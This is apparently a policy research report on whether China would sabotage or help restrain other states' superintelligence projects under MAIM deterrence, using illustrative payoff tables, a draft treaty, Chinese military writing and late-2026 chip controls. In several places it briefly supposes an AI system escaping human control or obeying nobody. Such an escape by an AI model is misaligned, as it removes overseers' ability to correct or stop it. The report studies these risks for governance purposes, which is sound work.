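Arnold thinks China can track American AI work more easily than the United States can track Chinese work. American laboratories are still lax about security, while Chinese ones work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens much more freely. But China would have to follow at least a dozen American laboratories, and they could improve their security.

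Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are problems with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging rivals to talk, inspect and give warning. They also say that, in most projections, going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months or years, which leaves time to react. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it gives much less support to MAIM as a prediction of what Beijing would do. If every race is hard to monitor, Beijing will have trouble monitoring this one, and it may act too late or against the wrong laboratory.

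Inspections would help, but they require the other state's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments gave them access, while most technical alternatives needed years of research. They also warned that covert data centres may be hard to find. An American government bent on dominance would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors, so Beijing would have to rely on its spies.

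### Would it accept the retaliation?

Delaney's strongest reason for doubting that China would attack another state's AI project is that China would fear escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. American data centres also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an attack meant to slow one AI project could look like the start of a much larger conflict.

However, sabotage comes in degrees. States already hack each other's computers, and China could begin with something deniable and see how Washington reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja think such early steps would show the United States where the limit lies. But nobody has defined that limit, and a laboratory can add computing power gradually without ever giving Beijing an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an unclear threat can still deter, as American threats to retaliate for attacks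 on the power grid seem to. But a leader who is reluctant to start a war can always use a vague limit as a reason to wait. Washington may also doubt China's threats, since, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Quiet sabotage may also stop working. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this kind of deterrence would probably slow AI, not stop it permanently, and if laboratories became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Beijing would then have to either do nothing or do something close to suicidal.

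Acting alone would also set a precedent that would hurt China. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which Beijing has called illegal throughout 2026. China could claim self-defence, as it did when it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but Washington could then make the same claim to justify attacking Chinese laboratories. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former national security official who wants Washington to consider strikes on Chinese data centres and to start preparing drills. American officials also discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, shortly before its first test.

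For these reasons, China is unlikely to use open force as a first move. It could slow American AI with less risk by tightening its controls on the minerals that chipmakers need.

### Two reasons for the same sabotage

MAIM combines two dangers that call for different behaviour from China. An American superintelligence might obey its owners and give them power over everybody else, or it might obey nobody. If Beijing sabotaged a laboratory to prevent the first, it would be defending its own position, and other countries might gain or lose by it. Sabotage to prevent the second would be an attempt to protect everyone, including Americans, so only that would be a public good in intent.

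The effect could be identical. A wrecked training run can't escape, whatever the saboteur was thinking. The motive still matters, because it decides what China would do next:

- A government worried about the American lead could steal the model instead of destroying it. Theft closes the gap, but it leaves two countries with a system that might escape.
- It would also be free to carry on with its own project. A government worried about escape would have to stop that as well.
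- It would ignore a careless laboratory in a weak country, which a government worried about escape would treat as an emergency.

Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, Washington would probably escalate. A China frightened enough to attack might therefore accept limits on its own AI work in exchange for limits on American work. Accepting them would be good evidence that China cared about more than leading in AI.

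China has shown little sign yet that it would act alone to stop another state's AI project. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on American laboratories to slow down, and the state-owned China Daily called this a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change its policy on releasing open models. But judging by its response to Covid-19, she expects Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

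### Three targets

Under the rule from the start of this report, a state acts when Δq × L + S is greater than C + R + D, so Beijing would have to believe this was true before it acted. For sabotage, Δq is the chance of disaster multiplied by the share of that chance that sabotage removes.

The first case is an American project. All the figures here are invented. Beijing would lose 1,000 units if the Party lost power (L). Sabotage removes only a quarter of that danger, because the Americans would rebuild, but it also gives Chinese laboratories extra time worth 10 (S). Beijing loses 5 by carrying out the operation (C) and 10 by setting the precedent (D). Retaliation (R) consists of new American sanctions, which would take away another 5, and some chance of a war in which Beijing would lose 800.

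| Invented figures | Starting case | Greater fear | Smaller risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that American AI ends Party rule | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that sabotage leads to war | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Δq | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Δq × L + S | 60 | 110 | 60 |
| C + R + D | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Decision | Holds back | Sabotages | Sabotages |

Sabotage breaks even for China if it puts the danger at 36%, or if it puts the risk of war at 5%. If bad intelligence gives Beijing only an even chance of hitting the right project in time, sabotage removes an eighth of the danger, and China would have to put the danger at 72% to break even.

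A change in either China's fear of American AI or the risk of war can reverse Beijing's decision, but fear looks more likely to change. A few months of rapid American progress could double that fear, while nothing in sight would make Washington more tolerant of an attack on its own soil. Beijing can reduce the risk of war by hiding its role, so any sabotage would probably begin as something it could deny.

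China has less to fear from a project in a US ally, such as France or Japan, unless the ally shares the result with Washington. Attacking the project could still bring in the United States, so R hardly falls. Washington might also restrain the ally without any Chinese action, since it wants to stay ahead and controls the supply of the best chips. That makes Δq small and sabotage less worthwhile than in the American case. China would more likely punish the ally's trade, as it did over the missile defence radar in South Korea, although that did not get the radar removed.

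The calculation differs again for a friendly state, such as Pakistan or one of the Gulf monarchies. China has little to fear from such a country's lead, so only an escape would worry it. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned about that. China might supply the project's chips, computing services or engineers, and could withdraw them without announcement, so Δq could be large and R small. The main drawback would be damage to the friendship, with the risk that the state turned to another supplier. The rule favours quiet pressure here, of the kind China used on Sudan, provided that Beijing believed the project was dangerous. Beijing may find that hard to accept, because it defends the same kind of work in its own laboratories.

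### What Chinese strategists have written

Chinese strategists have published very little about deterring a rival's AI project, so MAIM's forecast of Chinese behaviour is based mostly on American reasoning. The lack of publications doesn't show what China's armed forces have prepared, since they would not publish plans for sabotage.

The closest text is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches human ability in all areas. Both men teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the military's first large computer wargame. They warn that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that the best defence becomes "striking first". They also ask whether humans could supervise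 a system cleverer than themselves, and end by urging readers to guard against an enemy's surprise AGI attack.

So at least two senior Chinese officers have thought about both of MAIM's dangers. But they discuss war between states that already have such weapons, and they never propose stopping anyone from building them. In its afterword, the newspaper wrote that "no one can halt" technological development. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in Chinese military writing, which moved on to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models.

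Other sources support this. In the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) find that Chinese officers concentrate on fitting AI into their own forces. Yuan (2026) surveys Chinese articles, including one on how military AI changes the balance between attack and defence and another on how generative AI could strengthen armies. The "smart deterrence" that Asia Times describes means using AI to deter others, particularly over Taiwan.

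Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) come closer to the concern behind MAIM, arguing that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely. They recommend that China build up its own AI forces, promote global rules and look for common ground with Washington. Their summary does not suggest sabotage. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by scholars at Tsinghua University's CISS, similarly calls on the two countries to develop and govern AI together. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution.

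China's general doctrine of deterrence does leave room for more. *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), part of a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, lists preventing wars and protecting "ever-expanding national security and development interests" among the purposes of deterrence. The quotation is from the English version published by CSIS, an American think-tank. Nearly any American AI project could fall under that phrase, though the interests it refers to are China's own.

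### Has China ever done anything like this?

There is no clear case of China bearing a large burden alone to restrain a distant state for the benefit of others. In the cases covered so far, it acted alone only over harm to itself. It pressured North Korea with the Security Council's backing, and North Korea is a neighbour.

In a few older cases China did take on burdens, sometimes heavy ones, but each time it was looking after its own neighbourhood. In the 1960s it sent more than 300,000 troops to neighbouring North Vietnam to help against American bombing. This was expensive and dangerous, but Hanoi had asked for them. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam. In the 1980s it armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union, at a time when Soviet troops were on several of China's borders and the United States and other countries were also arming the rebels.

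China has also watched rivals acquire dangerous weapons without attacking them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, China helped Pakistan catch up instead of bombing India's reactors. It answered America's huge nuclear advantage by building a small arsenal that could survive an attack. Beijing has usually responded to a rival's weapon by catching up or helping another state do so, and Ding and Jiang recommend the same approach for AI.

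The Korean War is the best evidence for MAIM. In October 1950 China sent its army to fight the United States, which had hundreds of nuclear weapons when China had none. Mao's government feared American troops on its border and a threat to its year-old regime, and by China's own count nearly 200,000 of its soldiers died. A leadership that believed American AI was about to end Party rule might take a similar risk. But in 1950 Beijing could see the American army coming up the peninsula. It had also warned publicly what it would do if the advance continued, and it has given no such warning about AI.

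## Would China join the United States in stopping a third state's AI project?

If the United States were a partner, China would no longer have to fear American retaliation for stopping a third state's AI project. In the payment rule, R would then come mainly from the target, which might have little power to hurt China. But partnership would also bring back the free-rider problem, because each power could leave the work to the other. Two recent papers nevertheless rely on the United States and China acting together, by force if necessary.

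### A treaty run by two governments

The more detailed proposal is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

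Stopping third states is essential to the plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need permission. Outside monitored sites, nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

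An Executive Council governs the coalition, and the United States and China are its only initial members.

| Task | Who does it under the draft |
|---|---|
| Paying the regular budget | Council members, in shares they set themselves |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse |
| Ordering inspections of suspected sites | The Council, by consensus |
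| Checking that members comply | A technical body, plus separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts that receive all its information |
| Amending the treaty | The Council, by consensus |
| Enforcing the ban | Any member state, with a Council review afterwards |

Enforcement is supposed to start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or in an emergency, a member may hack a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member must announce its purpose, stop when the danger ends, and not use the attack to change the regime or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

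Much of this comes from nuclear treaties. Members may use AI chips under inspection, just as states without nuclear weapons may run reactors under inspection. Outsiders get no chips. Letting rivals into data centres is modelled on the Cold War, when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and Washington. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

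Their precedents for coercion would be much harder for China to accept. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. China objected to both bombing campaigns.

The draft also gives China less protection than it has at the UN. In the Security Council, China can veto a proposal to authorise force. Under the draft, a member may attack before the Executive Council rules. The Council apparently needs consensus to find an attack unjustified, so the attacker could block a ruling against itself. The clause also covers projects in member states, so the United States could cite the treaty to justify bombing a Chinese laboratory that it suspected of cheating.

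### Would leaders who stopped themselves also stop others?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might hesitate to use force, but argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would "likely also be concerned enough to follow through with enforcement".

The paper gives no evidence for this, but there is a good argument for it. A state that has stopped its own work can be overtaken by one that hasn't, so it has a reason to stop others besides the danger itself.

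China's record on other weapons suggests the opposite. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but in 2017 it vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks. It promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, then increased its purchases of Iranian oil while Iran enriched uranium to 60%. Both cases fit Kastner and colleagues' distinction between complying with a regime and making others comply.

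Syria's chemical weapons never threatened China, but an AI system that escaped human control might. Barnett's claim therefore depends on why Beijing had stopped its own AI development. If it feared losing control of AI, it would also fear a careless laboratory in any other country. If it had stopped only because Washington agreed to stop too, it might not think a project in a weaker country was worth a confrontation.

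### A ladder of contributions

China could help stop another state's AI project without bombing it. The table lists possible contributions, roughly from least to most demanding, with the nearest precedent for each.

| Contribution | Nearest precedent | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| Not vetoing | Libya, 2011; Red Sea, 2024 | Abstained, then criticised the air strikes that followed |
| Withholding its own chips and models | Nuclear export promises, 1996–97 | Ended most help to Iran, but still builds reactors in Pakistan |
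| Cutting other trade | North Korea, 2017–18 | Cut purchases by 88% in 2018, then enforced the bans less strictly |
| Supporting inspections | UN monitoring of Iran | Voted to create the panel of experts in 2010, vetoed its extension in 2026 |
| Sabotage | None known | |
| Force | Korea, 1950; Vietnam, 1979 | Fought on its own borders, for its own reasons |

Withholding chips may be the most useful of the less demanding steps. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Washington can therefore cut off most countries. But China has a growing chip industry, and a government that lost access to American chips would turn to China first. Russia has similarly weakened the pressure on North Korea by sending it oil. If China also refused to sell, the American ban would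 work, and China would lose only some sales and a customer's goodwill.

Models are harder for China to withhold, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of theirs. Beijing would have to restrict a model's publication before anyone knew which country would misuse it.

Denying chips also works less well each year. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100 times the draft's limit today would fit under it in about four years at the slow rate and just over one year at the fast rate.

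The payment rule shows why China might stop partway up the ladder. Suppose, using invented figures, that American controls alone leave a 2% chance that a third state's project causes a disaster that does China 1,000 units of damage.

| China's next step | Chance of disaster afterwards | Worth to China | Cost (C + R + D) | Concession needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds chips and models | 1.0% | 10 | 5 | None |
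| Cuts other trade | 0.7% | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Joins in sabotage or force | 0.1% | 6 | 60 | 54 |

China would take the first step unprompted, cut trade if Washington offered a concession worth 9, and refuse to use force whatever Washington was likely to offer. If Beijing thought the danger five times greater, cutting trade would be worth 15 to China, and it would need no concession. Using force would be worthwhile only if the danger were ten times greater.

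### What moved Beijing before

China has supported pressure on some governments and blocked it on others. Two conditions distinguish most of the cases where it supported pressure from those where it blocked it, and danger near China's border is not one of them.

| Case | American pressure or reward | Assurance that the regime would survive | Danger near China | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
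| Iran, 2010 | Strong | Partial: non-military measures only | No | Voted for sanctions |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Threat of air strikes | Yes: Assad had agreed to disarm | No | Voted for disarmament |
| North Korea, 2017 | Very strong | Yes: four public assurances | Yes | Voted for sanctions and cut trade |
| North Korea, 2022 | Weak | Yes, in words | Yes | Vetoed |
| Hormuz, April 2026 | Strong | No: the attackers had killed Iran's leader | No | Vetoed |
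| Iran monitoring, September 2026 | Strong | No | No | Vetoed |

In all three cases where China agreed, Washington was pressing hard and Beijing had some reason to think the targeted government would survive. At least one of these conditions was missing each time China refused. Danger near its border was neither necessary nor sufficient for China's vote, but the only country with which it sharply cut trade was a neighbor. Libya in February 2011 is an exception to this pattern, since China voted for sanctions without any assurance that Gaddafi would stay in power. It has cited what followed as a warning ever since.

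The table leaves out UN mandates because these votes were about creating or extending one. A mandate seems to affect whether China cuts trade, as the contrast between North Korea and Iran suggests, but China didn't need one for quiet steps such as pressing Sudan.

China has never demanded limits on the United States in return for helping to stop another state's weapons program. It backed sanctions on North Korea for testing nuclear weapons while the United States kept thousands of its own. Both countries gained from keeping nuclear weapons to a few states, and they could try the same with AI by continuing their own projects while stopping everyone else's. But China has more to fear from American AI than from any other country's, so it would probably want limits on the United States too. It would also want those limits to last, having watched Trump leave the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

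### The chip controls of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington announced a rule tightening its chip controls. It already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The new rule targets this practice, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes as a large grey market. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work (BIS 2026).

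The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs an American licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips, using Scher and colleagues' figure of 15,824 units per chip. If the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

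Most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, because Washington thinks the chips could end up in Chinese hands. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

A joint effort to stop a third state would need a very similar system, one that can trace who is using the chips, look behind shell companies and cut off a customer in a country that may not want to help. But the present system is aimed at China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that the restricted countries, apart from Macau, are those under American arms embargoes, which puts China on the same list as Iran and North Korea.

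Beijing objected to the method as well as the target. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures. If China later helped to police a third state's data centres, it would be enforcing the kind of rule it had condemned. Its own October 2025 rules on rare earths suggest it could do so despite its objections.

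The American rule also formally rescinds an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, so Beijing could fairly ask why it should restrict its own companies' open models.

### The same conditions in late 2026

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation", which makes a UN mandate on AI unlikely. He could still make a bilateral deal, and may well prefer one. But when China put its hardest pressure on another state's weapons programme, North Korea's in 2017, it had the authority of the UN Security Council.

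Washington could offer China relief from chip export controls, which could be a large S. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Beijing seems to agree, since it extended its suspension of the mineral ban later that month despite its threats. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and there is no sign that Washington has offered relief in return for help against a third state.

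An American promise not to overthrow a government is also worth less than it was in 2017, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

Washington is also not accepting any limit that would reassure China. Six big technology companies that signed an accord with the administration are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may catch dangerous behaviour, but the steps announced in December don't limit training or include anything China could check.

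Iran is the closest current test. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi shared an interest in keeping Hormuz open and in Iran not having a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Two months earlier, China had vetoed the extension of UN monitoring on Iran, so the two governments can share an aim without agreeing on any way to enforce it.

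### Whose friend is it?

The third state would probably have either the United States or China as a patron. Japan, France, Britain and Israel are aligned with Washington, while Pakistan, Iran and North Korea depend on Beijing in different ways. Barnett suggests that each power could bring in its own allies. This would suit China, because it could press Pakistan in private and would not have to help the United States bomb a partner. The United States did much the same in the 1970s and 1980s, when it pushed South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons programmes.

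But patrons make exceptions for their partners, as when Washington came to tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons and China apparently helped Pakistan build its own. An AI project in Israel or Pakistan would be a hard test of the arrangement, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of going easy on its partner. Barnett also warns that the arrangement breaks down if more states stop aligning with either power. India already aligns with neither, and Russia is too strong for Beijing to pressure into joining.

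### The price: chips and Taiwan

Kastner, Pearson and Rector's hold-up theory suggests that China would bargain over its cooperation. China would be indispensable because its chip industry could undo an American ban, and it could do without a deal because its own AI is good enough.

The draft treaty would make it much easier for China to buy chips, because it presumes that sales between members will be approved. Much of the November rule would then lose its purpose. But the treaty makes no such presumption for the machines that make chips, and it restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" on chips. If he is right, the treaty would keep China behind and dependent on factories in Taiwan. Beijing would probably ask for the machines. Washington would have good reason to refuse, because a country could join, build a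 chip industry and then leave, a risk that worries Scher and colleagues themselves.

Permission to buy older chips might not be worth much to China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, while they try to build their own.

Washington could lose more if Beijing wanted concessions on Taiwan in return for its help. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should do the right thing on the island, and Trump said that he did not support its independence, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who thinks that China has already gained on Taiwan and on technology restrictions while the United States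 has gained nothing. It also cites Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, who says Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If they are right, Beijing has little reason to help stop anyone's AI project in exchange for such gains.

Chinese strategists also doubt that the gains will last. Many expect American hostility to return after Trump leaves office and want to lock in limits on arms sales to Taiwan before then, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay. No president can bind the next one on Taiwan, so Beijing would have to accept a promise it expects Washington to break.

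Holding out makes sense only while China can safely wait. If a third state were weeks away from building a dangerous AI, bargaining over Taiwan might let the disaster happen. The theory also predicts that China will invest in an arrangement when its failure would hurt China badly, so a frightened Chinese government would ask for less.

### A cartel of two

In the 1960s China was itself the third state whose project others considered stopping. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Beijing denounced that year's treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites,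 and the Americans discouraged the idea.

India has made a similar complaint about the NPT ever since, and other governments could easily make it about the draft AI treaty. American and Chinese inspectors could read a French laboratory's training code and data and refuse it permission to train a model, but France would have no such power over the United States or China. France could recommend amendments, but the American and Chinese governments could ignore these and adopt their own. If France stayed outside the treaty, it would lose access to chips.

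Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, because the two powers are so influential and members could keep using chips. Members outside the Executive Council would also pay nothing towards the regular budget. Paying nothing is a better deal than Little Atlantis got, but Little Atlantis kept control of its own army.

Beijing would lose more than Washington if the two looked like a cartel. It has told 38 governments that its AI organisation in Shanghai offers them an equal voice. Brazil and Indonesia signed the organisation's agreement and are also on Washington's November licence list, so they would notice if China joined the country that put them on it. China has, however, been comfortable with its UN veto and its privileged status under the NPT. Adding Russia, France, Britain or India to the council would reduce other states' resentment, but each would get a veto under the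 draft's rules.

### Why it might say yes, and why it might not

China would have reason to join the United States because an escaped AI system could threaten the Communist Party wherever it was built. Acting with Washington would also remove the biggest risk of acting. Because chips still come from a few companies, China might only need to keep its own off the market and not veto action at the UN Security Council. Rivals have cooperated against nuclear proliferation before. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1977, Moscow warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western pressure helped to stop it. China put economic pressure on North Korea in 2017. These efforts did not prevent South Africa from building nuclear weapons or persuade North Korea to give up its own.

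The case against China joining is that Beijing sees American AI as the larger threat. Washington is using the tools of joint enforcement against China, and it has just fought a war, which China considers illegal, partly to stop another state's programme. Helping it against a third state would strengthen precedents that Washington could use against Chinese laboratories. On the evidence of late 2026, the case against is stronger for any measure beyond withholding chips and models, and Beijing would have to believe in the danger before it took even that step.

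China's record of relaxing pressure matters more with an AI project than it did with North Korea. The bans kept hurting North Korea after Chinese enforcement weakened, but an AI project might need only a few months of lax enforcement to train its model. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a trained model has been deleted, so tightening the controls again might achieve very little.
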